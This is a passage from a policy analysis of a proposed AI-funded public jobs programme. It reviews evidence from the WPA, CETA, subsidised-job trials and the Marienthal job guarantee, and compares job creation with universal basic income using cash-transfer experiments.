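Child care grants could also raise employment among people without grant-funded jobs. Quebec's child care programme raised the share of young children in care by about 14 percentage points, and employment among mothers with partners rose by about 8 points. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the US stabilisation grants raised the share of mothers of young children who were working or looking for work by about 3 points.

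If 10,000 grant-funded workers each looked after four infants who previously had no place, the Quebec ratio implies that about 22,000 more mothers would take jobs. The real number could be lower, because centres stay open longer than one worker's shift and some of the infants would already have had a grandparent or nanny caring for them, but it could still be as large as the number of care jobs.

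Elder care can also help relatives stay employed. Sperling notes that when a direct support professional quits, a parent or sibling may have to stop working to fill the gap. A reliable aide could let a daughter keep her job, but a count of grant-funded workers would not include the benefit of the daughter's wages and taxes.

The Work Protection Administration should report these gains separately from its own jobs, because it can verify a child care worker's job from payroll records but can only estimate how many parents would otherwise have stayed at home. The gains would be smaller in a slump. A mother who gets a nursery place and starts looking for work counts as unemployed until she finds some, so if employers weren't hiring, better child care could at first raise U-4.

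## Whether past job programmes raised employment

Past public employment programmes usually gave people work while they were funded, but total employment probably rose by less than the number of jobs they paid for. The shortfall depended mainly on whether private employers were short of workers and whether local governments spent the money on posts they would have filled anyway. After the jobs ended, participants were on average little more likely to have work than similar non-participants.

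### How 100 funded posts shrink

Suppose a city wins a grant for 100 home care aides at $75,000 each, or $7.5 million a year. It had already budgeted for 20 of them, so it moves those 20 onto the grant and uses the savings to cut property taxes. This is called fiscal substitution, and it means the grant adds 80 jobs rather than 100.

Some people will leave other employers to fill those posts. If a nursing home loses an aide to the city and replaces her with an unemployed person, total employment still rises by one. If the nursing home cannot replace her, its loss cancels the city's gain, an effect economists call crowding out. The table uses made-up but plausible numbers to compare a slump with a tight labour market, in which employers struggle to find staff.

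| | Slump | Tight labour market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funded posts | 100 | 100 |
| Posts the city would have paid for anyway | 20 | 20 |
| Additional posts | 80 | 80 |
| Recruits who leave other employers | 20 | 60 |
| Their old jobs that stay empty | 2 | 30 |
| Net jobs | 78 | 50 |
| Cost per net job | $96,000 | $150,000 |

In a slump, the nursing home gets plenty of applicants for its vacancy. The new aides' spending can also support jobs in shops and cafés, which the table leaves out. When workers are scarce, the nursing home may have to raise pay to keep its staff, or close a ward. Extra spending then tends to raise prices more than employment, and the Federal Reserve may respond by raising interest rates, which would reduce employment elsewhere.

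Fiscal substitution also depends on the state of the economy. A city short of money has more reason to pay its existing staff with a federal grant. But if it would otherwise have laid them off, the grant has saved their jobs, and those count as net jobs too.

At the rates in the table, the 42,000 jobs the AI tax could fund now would add about 33,000 net jobs in a slump and 21,000 in a tight labour market. With unemployment at 4 percent, the lower figure is probably the better guide now.

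### The Works Progress Administration

The Works Progress Administration employed more than 8 million people between 1935 and 1943, and about 3.3 million at its peak in 1938. Grinker (1996) estimates in *Public Sector Job Creation* that the programme employed 31 percent of the unemployed at its height. The same share of today's unemployed would be about 2.1 million people, 50 times the number of jobs the AI tax could fund at current AI sales.

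The agency could afford so many workers because it spent most of its money on wages. Each worker cost $61 a month, of which 76 percent went on wages, about 18 percent on materials and only $2 on administration. Harry Hopkins, who ran the agency, chose projects that needed many hands. Harold Ickes ran the Public Works Administration, which paid private contractors to build dams and bridges. American Heritage's *Jobs For The Unemployed* reports that Ickes's agency gave steady work to half a million unemployed people, though it also supported many jobs in private firms.

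Monthly pay depended on the worker's skill, the region and the size of the town. At first it ranged from $19 for an unskilled labourer in the rural South to $94 for a professional in a large northern city. Most workers earned more than they would have received in relief but less than in a full-time private job. Officials wanted workers to leave when a private employer had work for them.

Many unemployed people did not qualify. Applicants normally had to prove that they were poor, so a laid-off bookkeeper with savings could be turned away. The agency generally gave only one job per household, usually to the man, and a woman whose husband was fit to work had little chance of getting one. Congress later barred non-citizens and, in 1939, required most people who had worked for 18 months in a row to leave for at least 30 days.

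The workers built or repaired 651,000 miles of road and 120,000 buildings, by Grinker's count, and served nearly 600 million school lunches, according to American Heritage. The magazine concedes that many workers were not very productive and that Hopkins's haste led to waste. One estimate put the avoidable expense at up to $1 billion, more than eight months of the agency's usual spending. The roads and schools were still useful, whether or not every job added to total employment.

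The effect on employment is harder to establish. Official statistics at the time counted people on relief projects as unemployed. Darity and Milam (2020), in *The Case for a Federal Job Guarantee Program*, point out that if they are counted as employed, unemployment fell from nearly 23 percent to 10 percent in Roosevelt's first term, rather than to 17 percent. They are right to count paid relief work as employment, but the seven-point difference is the share of the workforce that the programmes employed. It would equal the programmes' effect on employment only if none of those people would otherwise have had private jobs and the programmes neither created nor destroyed jobs elsewhere.

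Even the number of people hired can overstate how many gained work. The Civil Works Administration, a short-lived forerunner that Hopkins also ran, employed 4 million people in the winter of 1933 to 1934. Half of them came from an existing relief agency, so at most 2 million were newly at work.

*The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market* (Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, 2007) followed major cities month by month and found that private employment fell and private earnings rose after unexpected increases in relief spending. The study focused on unexpected increases because the government sent more money to places where private jobs were disappearing, so in a simple comparison of cities, relief jobs would seem to crowd out private ones even if they didn't. The findings fit employers' complaints that work relief made hiring harder, even though millions of people were looking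 for work. One likely reason is that a relief job was fairly secure, while a private job might last only a few weeks.

*Understanding policy responses to weak labor demand*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis overview (Mohr and Narayan, 2026), reports mixed results from earlier studies of the New Deal programmes. These studies found that the programmes increased household consumption and reduced crime and deaths from several causes, but may have crowded out private jobs in some cases.

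Ayushi Narayan's *Large-Scale Public Hiring, Wages, and Community Outcomes* uses differences in the Works Progress Administration's wage schedule to compare places where it paid more with places where it paid less. Higher pay led more people to work for the programme but did not lower unemployment. The extra workers may have left private employers, or they may not have been looking for work before, but the study does not show which. Private wages probably rose by less than programme wages, if at all.

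She compared higher pay with lower pay, not the programme with no programme, so her finding does not mean that the whole programme failed to reduce unemployment. It does suggest that a grant recipient who raises pay to attract applicants may not reach more unemployed people. Higher pay did, however, make teenage boys in the workers' households less likely to leave school early, perhaps because their families needed the boys' wages less.

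The programme's longer-term effect on employment cannot be separated from the effect of the Second World War. Arms factories and the armed forces took on millions of people, and the government closed the agency in 1943 because few people still needed it.

### Public service jobs under the 1973 Act

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 is the closest US precedent for Casar's grants. The federal government paid states, cities and counties to hire unemployed people, and some of those governments placed workers with nonprofits. Funding for these public service jobs started at $370 million in 1973 and grew after a recession pushed up unemployment. Enrolment peaked at about 750,000 under President Carter, and the budget was $4.1 billion in fiscal 1979, or more than $18 billion at today's prices. That is nearly five times what the AI tax would raise now.

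Researchers disagreed widely about how many jobs the grants added. Richard Nathan, Robert Cook and Lane Rawlins relied on observers who followed a sample of state and local governments and judged what each would have done without the grant. Mayors could not be relied on to say, because the law forbade using the grants for jobs a city would have filled anyway, and an honest answer might have lost the city its funding. Grinker reports that the three researchers concluded that roughly one worker in five held such a job.

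George Johnson and James Tomola got a far worse result in 1977 with a statistical model. They estimated how many people state and local governments would normally employ and how much employment rose when federal job money arrived. Substitution was limited at first but approached 100 percent after about a year and a half. Michael Borus and Daniel Hamermesh later found that reasonable changes to such a model could produce very different answers.

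The estimate of one in five seems more credible, because the observers knew the budgets and the people involved, whereas the model relied on national employment figures, in which the effect of a fairly small programme is hard to detect. But the observers may have missed some substitution that officials had good reason to hide. Substitution may also have grown over time. A city would rarely sack a clerk to replace her with a federally funded one, but it might leave her post empty when she retired and give her work to someone paid from the grant.

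That is a particular danger for Casar's programme, which would favour permanent jobs. Comparing a city's payroll before and just after the grant would miss most of the problem, so the Work Protection Administration would need to keep checking whether the city was still filling its own vacancies.

William Mirengoff and Lester Rindler found that the governments with the worst budget problems added the fewest jobs, while those with few such problems added the most. In some cases, the number of jobs added understates the benefit. If a city in financial trouble used the grant to keep a library open, its payroll would not grow, but the librarians would keep jobs they would otherwise have lost. Nathan and his colleagues treated such cases separately from substitution.

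In 1976 Congress tried to reduce substitution by putting many new workers on special projects outside regular government departments. It also directed more of the jobs to the long-term unemployed. Most researchers regard the next two years as fairly successful, because local governments could still find recruits skilled enough to do useful work.

Then enrolment grew too fast. The Labor Department pressed local governments to fill posts, and some hired people who did not qualify. Newspapers reported fraud and waste. In 1978 Congress responded by making the eligibility rules much stricter, limiting how long participants could stay and capping their pay. Local governments found the new recruits harder to place and supervise, so they sent many to nonprofits, some of which did work of little value. Nathan later recalled jobs at sex therapy clinics, experimental theatre groups and yoga centres,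 which made the programme easier to criticise.

Ronald Reagan campaigned against the programme, and his administration ended the public service jobs in 1981. The rest of the Act lapsed the following year. The stories of abuse did more political damage than the evidence on employment seems to justify, but they came from real weaknesses that a new programme could repeat. Hiring 750,000 people under changing rules made mistakes likely, while hiring 42,000 would leave more time to check applications, unless recipients had to fill every post within weeks.

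The programme also came late. Clifford Johnson, whom Grinker quotes, found that the extra spending on public works and jobs gave the economy little help until more than two and a half years after the recession's low point. By then more private employers were hiring again, so each funded job was likely to add less to total employment. Casar's tax rates would rise automatically with U-4, avoiding one political delay, but grant recipients would still have to apply, win approval and recruit.

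### Short jobs in and after the 2009 recession

In the next deep recession, the government mostly subsidised jobs with other employers. The 2009 stimulus law provided $1.3 billion for subsidised jobs in 39 states, according to Government Executive (2016). States used it to place about 260,000 people, roughly half of them young people in summer jobs. That averages about $5,000 per placement, compared with the $75,000 assumed for a year in one of Casar's jobs.

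States could act quickly because they already had welfare agencies. Many offered to pay the whole wage, and private firms were among the employers. But Congress let the funding expire in September 2010, when unemployment was still around 9.5 percent. No randomised trial covered the national effort, so its net effect on employment is uncertain. With unemployment so high, it probably displaced little other hiring, but some firms may have used fully subsidised workers for jobs they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

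The 2010 census offers better evidence on how a short public job affects the person who gets it. The government hired more than 850,000 people that year, mostly to collect data. Mohr and Narayan report that the work made no difference to the average recruit's later employment or pay, but greatly helped applicants who had only just passed the hiring test. In 2023, they were 28 percentage points more likely to have a paid job than those who had only just failed. They also earned nearly $6,000 a year more on average after 2010, because more of them were working.

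The comparison is persuasive because people just above and just below a pass mark should be much alike. The effect is still surprisingly large for a job that usually lasted weeks. Mohr and Narayan suggest that having passed a background check and held a position of trust may have reassured later employers. That reassurance would help a laid-off accountant with 20 years of references less.

MDRC, a research organisation that tests social programmes, led randomised trials of subsidised jobs in the following decade. Staff used a lottery to assign some applicants to a programme offering a temporary subsidised job, while the others could use other available help. Participants included people leaving prison, parents who owed child support, welfare recipients and young people who were not working or studying. Because assignment was random, later differences in employment could be attributed to the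 programme.

Danielle Cummings and Dan Bloom reviewed 13 programmes in 2020. Employment generally rose while the subsidised jobs lasted, but the gain often shrank afterwards. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, summarise the review as finding some evidence of higher employment after the subsidies expired, particularly among the most disadvantaged participants. The jobs seem to have been most helpful for people who were otherwise unlikely to be hired.

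These trials do not measure the net change in jobs. A participant who later gets a permanent warehouse job counts as a success, even if another applicant would otherwise have got it. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this in a large randomised study of job counselling in France, and found that some of the gains came at the expense of jobseekers who got no counselling. Subsidised employment should displace fewer jobseekers while it lasts, because it adds jobs as well as helping people compete for existing ones.

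### The job guarantee in Marienthal

The best study of a job guarantee in a rich country comes from the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl. The town includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal, where Marie Jahoda and her colleagues in the 1930s studied the despair that followed the factory's closure. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident there who had been unemployed for at least nine months.

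Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner helped to design the programme so that they could measure its effects. They paired the first 62 participants with similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to begin in October 2020 and the other in February 2021. Each group had about eight weeks of preparation before starting work. The staggered start let the researchers compare, for a few months, people in jobs with people who were about to get them.

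The jobs were voluntary, and people who declined one could keep their unemployment benefit. Everyone who was offered a job after the preparation accepted it. Some participants went to ordinary employers, and the employment service paid all their labour costs for the first three months and two thirds for the next nine. Most worked for a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, renovation and child care, and that adapted tasks and hours to their health and family duties. Pay started at the legal minimum for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, which was less than half the town's average wage.

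The table shows the results in February 2021, when only the early starters had begun work. The wellbeing scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Early starters | Late starters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of days in employment since October 2020 | 53 percent | 6 percent |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| General wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Benefits of work, such as activity, social contact and recognition | 0.68 | 0.57 |

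The researchers found no clear effect on physical health, anxiety or depression. That makes the gains in wellbeing more believable, because participants who were trying to please the interviewers would probably have claimed to feel better in every way. The sample was small, though, with only 19 people on each side of the income comparison.

A comparison with up to 64 long-term unemployed people in similar towns suggests that the main benefits lasted into 2022. But only about a third of the people whom the researchers approached in those towns answered the surveys, so official employment records are a safer guide than the wellbeing scores. Those records cover three and a half years:

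| Average days per person | Marienthal participants | Similar people elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidised employment | 556 | 38 |
| Unsubsidised employment | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employment | 17 | 8 |
| All employment | 771 | 216 |

The guarantee raised employment mainly by employing people directly, as its designers intended. About 93 percent of the extra employment was in subsidised jobs. Unsubsidised work also increased, which is encouraging, but by only 29 days per person.

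Kasy and Lehner compared the town with a weighted average of similar municipalities. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to that average, a larger drop than in any of the 25 municipalities they used as a check. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise, so there was no sign that the guaranteed jobs had put other residents out of work. People approaching nine months without work did not appear to stop looking, and they found jobs faster than their counterparts elsewhere.

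The evidence on total unemployment is weaker than the study's summary implies. Unemployment fell by about one percentage point relative to the twin, but the same check showed relative falls at least as large in roughly three in ten of the other municipalities, which had no guarantee. If every guaranteed job had displaced another worker, about 60 people in a labour force of about 4,000 would have lost work, which the researchers could have detected. If one in five had done so, the number would have been 12, too few to detect. The results therefore make complete crowding out unlikely but cannot rule out the rate of substitution that Nathan and his colleagues found in the United States.

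The guarantee cost the public less than the wages it paid, because most participants would otherwise have received benefits. Over the whole period, it added €242 a month to public spending on each person, or less than €7,000 for each additional year of employment. Without the saving on benefits, the figure would be about €20,000. An American programme for the long-term unemployed would save much less on benefits, since most states stop paying unemployment insurance after 26 weeks or sooner.

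In July 2022, 37 of the original 62 people were working in the programme and eight were working outside it, according to the OECD's *MAGMA a job guarantee pilot project*. The other 17 could not take part because they were ill or had moved away. Later arrivals brought the number of eligible people to 112, of whom 80 found work at some point: 45 at the social enterprise, 22 with a subsidised employer and 13 without any subsidy.

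The employment records end in March 2024, when the guarantee ended, so they don't show how the people still at the social enterprise fared without it. Spending per person fell after the first 18 months as more participants moved into unsubsidised work. It would be useful to know how many of the 22 subsidised employers kept their workers, because a lasting job with an ordinary firm would cost the public nothing further.

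India has tested the idea on a far larger scale, with a scheme that promises rural households at least 100 days of manual work a year. Mohr and Narayan say studies have found higher employment and wages but also some crowding out of private work. But a randomised study by Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues found that running the scheme better did not reduce private employment. These results come from poor villages with seasonal farm work, so they are a weak guide to American cities.

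### Public jobs compared with other programmes

The Marienthal programme was unusual because its goal was the job itself. Most studies measure whether participants are more likely to be employed after a programme ends, and public jobs do badly by that standard.

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) collects 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for the unemployed around the world. The table shows the average effect on participants' chance of being employed, in percentage points, at three times after the programme. The last column shows the share of longer-term estimates that were positive and statistically significant, including estimates from studies that measured success by something other than employment.

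| Programme | Up to one year | One to two years | More than two years | Clearly positive in the longer term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public sector jobs | 3.6 | −1.1 | 0.8 | 27 percent |
| Subsidised private jobs | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 | 88 percent |
| Help with job search | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 43 percent |
| All programmes, including training | 1.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 61 percent |

Public jobs remained among the least effective programmes after the researchers allowed for differences in participants and countries. One explanation is that people stop looking for other work while they have a public job, and the experience may not impress private employers enough to make up for the time not spent searching.

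The advantage of private subsidies is less certain than the table suggests. The 21.1 figure comes from only 16 estimates, and when Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, the effect did not grow, so the studies that reported longer-term results may have covered better programmes. Private employers can keep workers they like, which is an advantage, but they can also take subsidies for people they would have hired anyway.

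The evidence on public jobs is thinner still. It consists of 76 estimates, none from a randomised trial, and only six measure the effect on the chance of employment after more than two years. Governments often give public jobs to the people whom private employers are least likely to hire. A study that did not fully account for this would make the jobs look less useful than they were.

These studies also provide little evidence on net jobs. They compare participants with similar people outside the programme and do not count workers the programme displaced. They also usually leave out the jobs the programme itself provided. Participants who work in public jobs for three years and then become unemployed have gained three years of wages, but the average effect in the table would be zero.

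Two other findings are more favourable to Casar's plan. Programmes of all kinds tended to do better when economic growth was slow, and they helped the long-term unemployed more than people who had recently lost their jobs. The first finding relies heavily on data from German programmes in the early 2000s, and the researchers could not tell whether slow growth made the programmes more useful or changed who joined them. Still, the findings support spending more on jobs when unemployment is high and giving priority to people who have been out of work for months.

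### Whether the results apply to skilled workers

Few of the people in these studies resemble a translator or programmer who has lost a well-paid career to AI. The first Marienthal participants had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years. Nearly a third had a recorded health condition, and more than half had no more than the legal minimum of schooling. A minimum-wage job raised their income by over 40 percent, but it would be a large pay cut for most programmers, who would probably spend months looking for something better before accepting one.

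Some skilled people end up in the same position. UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work* quotes a 60-year-old participant with several degrees who had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years. Employers considered him too old, too expensive or overqualified. The programme gave him work documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum, and he described it as extremely valuable. His case shows that a guarantee can make use of a professional's abilities, but not how often it would.

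Under the 1973 Act, local governments made good use of recruits who had worked before and struggled with those who had not, which suggests that displaced professionals would be easier to employ usefully than the people most programmes serve. An unemployed accountant could help a city with its books within days. But the city would probably have hired an accountant anyway, so the risk of fiscal substitution would be higher than for a home-repair trainee. The Work Protection Administration would therefore have to be strictest in the occupations where recruits could contribute most, to ensure that the posts it funds would not have existed otherwise.

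Whether the job losses are permanent could matter even more than the workers' skills. In an ordinary recession, a temporary public job can support a builder until builders are in demand again. But if AI has taken over most translation, a year of publicly funded translation only delays a translator's search for a new occupation. A job that taught her to do something else, or one that could last until she retired, would help her more.

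Permanent jobs would make the poor results after short programmes less relevant, because workers would not need to find another employer. However, none of the American programmes tested this. The Works Progress Administration expected its workers to return to private jobs, and Congress limited how long people could stay in public service jobs under the 1973 Act. Austria's Marienthal guarantee also ended after three and a half years. Permanent posts would give local governments more time to let the posts they fund themselves lapse and use the programme's workers instead. If private employers started hiring again, a secure public job might also keep some people from moving to better-paid, more productive work.

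## Job creation compared with universal basic income

For the same money, a jobs programme does more for each person it reaches, but cash can help people whom no employer would hire. The AI tax would raise far too little to pay for a universal basic income. The $3 billion that would fund tens of thousands of jobs would give each of the 270 million adults in the US about $11 a year. Giving cash only to people who are out of work would cost far less than a universal basic income, which makes it a more serious alternative to Casar's plan.

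### Casar's objection to basic income

Casar told DealBook that he finds "a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic" because Americans want to contribute, according to TaxProf Blog. He sounded milder in a September interview quoted by Common Dreams, where he said that everybody getting a little money "could be a good thing", as could shorter working hours. In that interview, he called unemployment of 10 or 20 percent "dystopic" and accused Silicon Valley of wanting to make it tolerable with "a little bit of UBI". So he seems to object more to replacing jobs with cash than to cash itself.

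His case for jobs rests on three claims:

1. People who lose their work to AI want to work.
2. The country has plenty of useful work that nobody is doing.
3. A cash payment leaves the people without work and the work undone.

There is good evidence for the first claim, though some of it comes from unusual settings. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2025), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group was paid to record their neighbours' activities for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Another got the same money without the work, and the third served as a comparison. After two months, the job had improved wellbeing much more than the cash had, and two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugees with almost no other way to fill their days may value a job more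 than a laid-off accountant would, but people in Marienthal also readily took the guaranteed jobs.

The second claim is true today, as shortages of housing and care show, but not everyone who loses an office job could do that work.

The third claim is only partly true. A family with an extra $1,000 a month can pay for a nursery place or a new boiler, and that spending supports jobs. But no household will pay to resurface a road or keep a library open. Cash can also give people time for unpaid work, such as caring for a parent, though they may not use it that way. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month worked a little less and used the time mainly for leisure. Recipients did not spend noticeably more time on child care.

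Kasy and Lehner worked on both the Marienthal job guarantee and a German trial of basic income. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), they argue that cash provides security and freedom but doesn't by itself provide social contact, status or daily structure. They think the long-term unemployed miss these things most and so would gain more from a job, while most other people might gain more from cash.

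Casar's claims therefore support offering jobs to unemployed people who can do them, but they don't justify denying anyone cash. A country could pay a basic income and also offer a job to everyone who wants one, as Kasy and Lehner recommend.

Sperling instead objects that equal payments waste money on people who don't need them. He would rather address specific problems, such as unaffordable care and low wages. Supporters of basic income reply that voters protect programmes that benefit everyone. Sperling answers that the government could win much of that support by extending benefits to the middle class, without paying the rich.

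He also notes that Roosevelt's officials rejected unconditional payments as "repugnant to American ideals of self-reliance", even when cash was more efficient than a jobs programme. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* likewise argues that basic income overlooks the dignity of having a job. These arguments help explain the political appeal of work, but people can also find dignity in raising children or caring for a neighbour.

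### How supporters of basic income reply

Cash can reach people whom a jobs programme would miss. A woman who looks after her father full time can't take a 30-hour job, the shortest Casar's bill would fund, and neither can someone with a severe illness. Employers may also refuse to hire people with criminal records or long gaps in their work history. The government could help these groups through targeted benefits, but applicants would have to prove they qualified, and officials would wrongly reject some who did. Kasy and Lehner add that a payment to everyone carries no stigma, because receiving it does not mark anyone as a failure.

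A basic income could also let workers refuse bad jobs. Suppose a warehouse manager demands unpaid overtime. A worker with no other income may be unable to pay next month's rent if she refuses and loses her job, but with $1,000 a month coming in she can afford to say no, or to quit and look for something better. Managers who know this may treat everyone better, including staff who never threaten to leave. A benefit that depends on having a job makes quitting harder, since a worker who quits loses the benefit along with the wage.

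Some critics fear that employers would cut the wages of staff who received a basic income, since they would need the money less. This seems unlikely, because workers with another income can usually turn down low pay more easily. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of such wage cuts in the German trial. But the American trial also found no sign that cash led to better jobs. Its researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour, and even small improvements in working conditions. Three years of payments may not be long enough for people to risk changing careers.

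Like a basic income, a job guarantee would give workers bargaining power, because no private employer could keep staff on terms worse than the public job. Casar's bill would pay for 42,000 jobs, too few for a warehouse worker to count on getting one, so it would not give workers that bargaining power.

Finally, a basic income needs no agency to decide what work is worth doing. Nobody has to write a grant application, and no official can steer money to a favoured city. Kasy and Lehner argue more generally that if people know what is good for them, attaching a work requirement to a payment can only make them worse off, because anyone who wants to work can do so without one. The argument is sound if jobs are available, but it covers only the recipient's welfare. For example, a neighbourhood may badly need a water main repaired even if none of its residents would choose to do the work.

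### What each would cost

A basic income of $1,000 a month for 270 million adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about a tenth of US GDP. The AI tax at its starting rate could raise that much only if AI sales reached $108 trillion a year, more than three times US GDP.

Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month, would go further. In *Tax the Bots*, he proposes replacing taxes on labour with taxes on AI and using some of the money for basic income. He is right that a 3 percent tax on AI revenue could raise billions very quickly, but federal payroll taxes alone raise more than $1.7 trillion a year. An AI tax of a few billion could not replace them, let alone pay for a basic income.

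The $3.24 trillion overstates the burden on taxpayers as a group, because most of them would receive the payment too. Imagine a country in which the average adult earns $60,000. It pays every adult $12,000 a year and funds this with an additional 20 percent income tax:

| Yearly earnings | Extra tax | Payment | Net gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 gain |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 gain |
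| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | None |
| $150,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 loss |

Someone earning $60,000 would pay $12,000 in tax and get the same amount back. But everyone would keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earned, which could discourage some people from working.

Most of the expense of a universal basic income comes from paying everyone. Paying $12,000 a year only to the 1.7 million people who make up one percentage point of unemployment would cost $20.4 billion, compared with $127.5 billion to employ them at $75,000 each. The $75,000 could fund one job with a $50,000 wage and health insurance, or payments of $12,000 to six people. At current AI sales, the tax could fund $12,000 payments to about 325,000 people if Congress spent all the revenue on them.

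The comparison is a little unfair to jobs because it omits the value of the work, such as making houses dry and safe. If residents valued a home-repair worker's output at $40,000 a year, the community would get back more than half of the $75,000. A cash payment produces nothing directly, but it also uses few resources because it mostly transfers money from one person to another.

### Sperling's trillion-dollar saving

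Sperling claims that the government could fund 20 million jobs and several other kinds of aid for roughly $1 trillion less than a basic income would cost. He estimates that Yang's plan would cost over $3 trillion a year and a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about $3.6 trillion.

His list is slightly ambiguous. The table assumes that about 14 million families have a child under six and a working parent, and that 50 million people receive $10,000 each in wage bonuses, wage insurance or training.

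| Sperling's package | Calculation | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 20 million × $75,000 | $1.5 trillion |
| Payments to working families with young children | 14 million × $10,000 | $0.14 trillion |
| Wage bonuses, wage insurance or training | 50 million × $10,000 | $0.5 trillion |
| Total | | $2.14 trillion |

That is about $0.9 trillion less than Yang's plan and $1.5 trillion less than Altman's, so the claim holds. If Sperling meant $10,000 in bonuses for 50 million people and another $10,000 each for insurance or training, the total would be $2.64 trillion, which is about $0.4 trillion less than Yang's plan and $1 trillion less than Altman's.

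The comparison makes the saving look more important than it is, because it ignores how much of the cost of a basic income would return to taxpayers as payments. It is also hard to imagine who would fill 20 million jobs today, when about 7 million people are unemployed. That many jobs would make more sense if unemployment reached 20 percent, the top of Amodei's forecast, with about 34 million people out of work. Even then, giving each of them a $75,000 job would cost $2.55 trillion, less than paying every adult $1,000 a month. An unemployed person would also be much better off with the job than with $12,000 a year from a basic income.

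### Experiments with cash

From 2020 to 2023, the nonprofit OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of basic income. Its partners paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the $1,000 payments raised by 40 percent. Pathways to Work, a federal service that reviews studies of employment programmes, gives the study a high rating and reports that 58 percent of participants had a job at the start.

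Vivalt and colleagues found a modest fall in work:

- The share of people working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the comparison group.
- Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much.
- People who were out of work stayed out for 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8.
- For each dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so it was still 72 cents better off.

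Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were not noticeably more likely to start one. They also felt better in the first year, but the difference disappeared in the second. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* reports that OpenAI funded $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments. OpenAI had an interest in positive findings because its chief executive favours cash payments, so it is reassuring that the researchers published mixed results.

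Bernhard and colleagues found that the German trial had no effect on employment, which seems at first to contradict the American trial's result. From June 2021 to May 2024, about 140,000 private donors funded payments of €1,200 a month to 122 people, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The recipients were 21 to 40 and lived alone. The Frankfurt School says the trial was for working people who took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. The study compared 107 of the recipients with 1,580 people who got no payment. About 3 percent of recipients moved to part-time work, average hours fell by 1.3 a week, and enrolment in training or education rose by about 3 percentage points.

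But with only 107 recipients, the researchers could rule out only employment changes of more than five percentage points in either direction, so they could have missed a fall as large as the American 4.1 points. Hours fell by about the same amount in both countries. The two trials are compatible with the same modest reduction in work. Public revenue fell by about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5 percent of the payment, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be zero.

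The results for wellbeing differ more. In *Cash transfers, mental health and agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found large improvements in mental health among the German recipients, who also saved more, slept more and spent more time with friends. About 80 percent of the gains remained more than a year after the payments stopped, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026). Kasy and Lehner suggest that the German payments were large and predictable enough for people to change their lives. That may be right, since the payments raised household income by 46 to 110 percent. But the Germans also lived alone and had steadier work than the Americans, so the size of the payments may not fully explain the difference.

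In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as their basic unemployment benefit, and let them keep it if they found work. This removed a reason to stay unemployed, but Jouko Verho and colleagues found no clear increase in employment in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than non-recipients, but the government had also tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the payments. Recipients also reported better wellbeing, but most people invited to the survey did not respond.

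Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Unlike the trials, their study captures the jobs that the extra spending supports in shops and restaurants, because the whole state gets the money. But the dividend is small, and it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Bernie Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

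| | OpenResearch | German pilot | Finland | Alaska |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years | $1,000 to $3,284 a year recently |
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes | 122 working people | 2,000 unemployed people | Nearly all residents |
| Work | Participation down 4.1 points | No clear effect on employment | No clear effect in the first year | More part-time work, same total employment |
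| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year only | Higher, and mostly lasting | Higher in a survey with few replies | Not part of the study |

Taken together, the studies do not suggest that large numbers of people would stop working if they received $1,000 a month. They also provide little evidence that cash leads people to better jobs.

### Why mass unemployment would change the results

The German recipients had jobs, so the finding that they did not quit would be irrelevant if AI had already eliminated those jobs. A small reduction in work would also matter less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people are competing for ten vacancies and four stop looking, employers can still fill all ten. Any loss of output from a basic income would therefore be smaller in a slump than the trials suggest.

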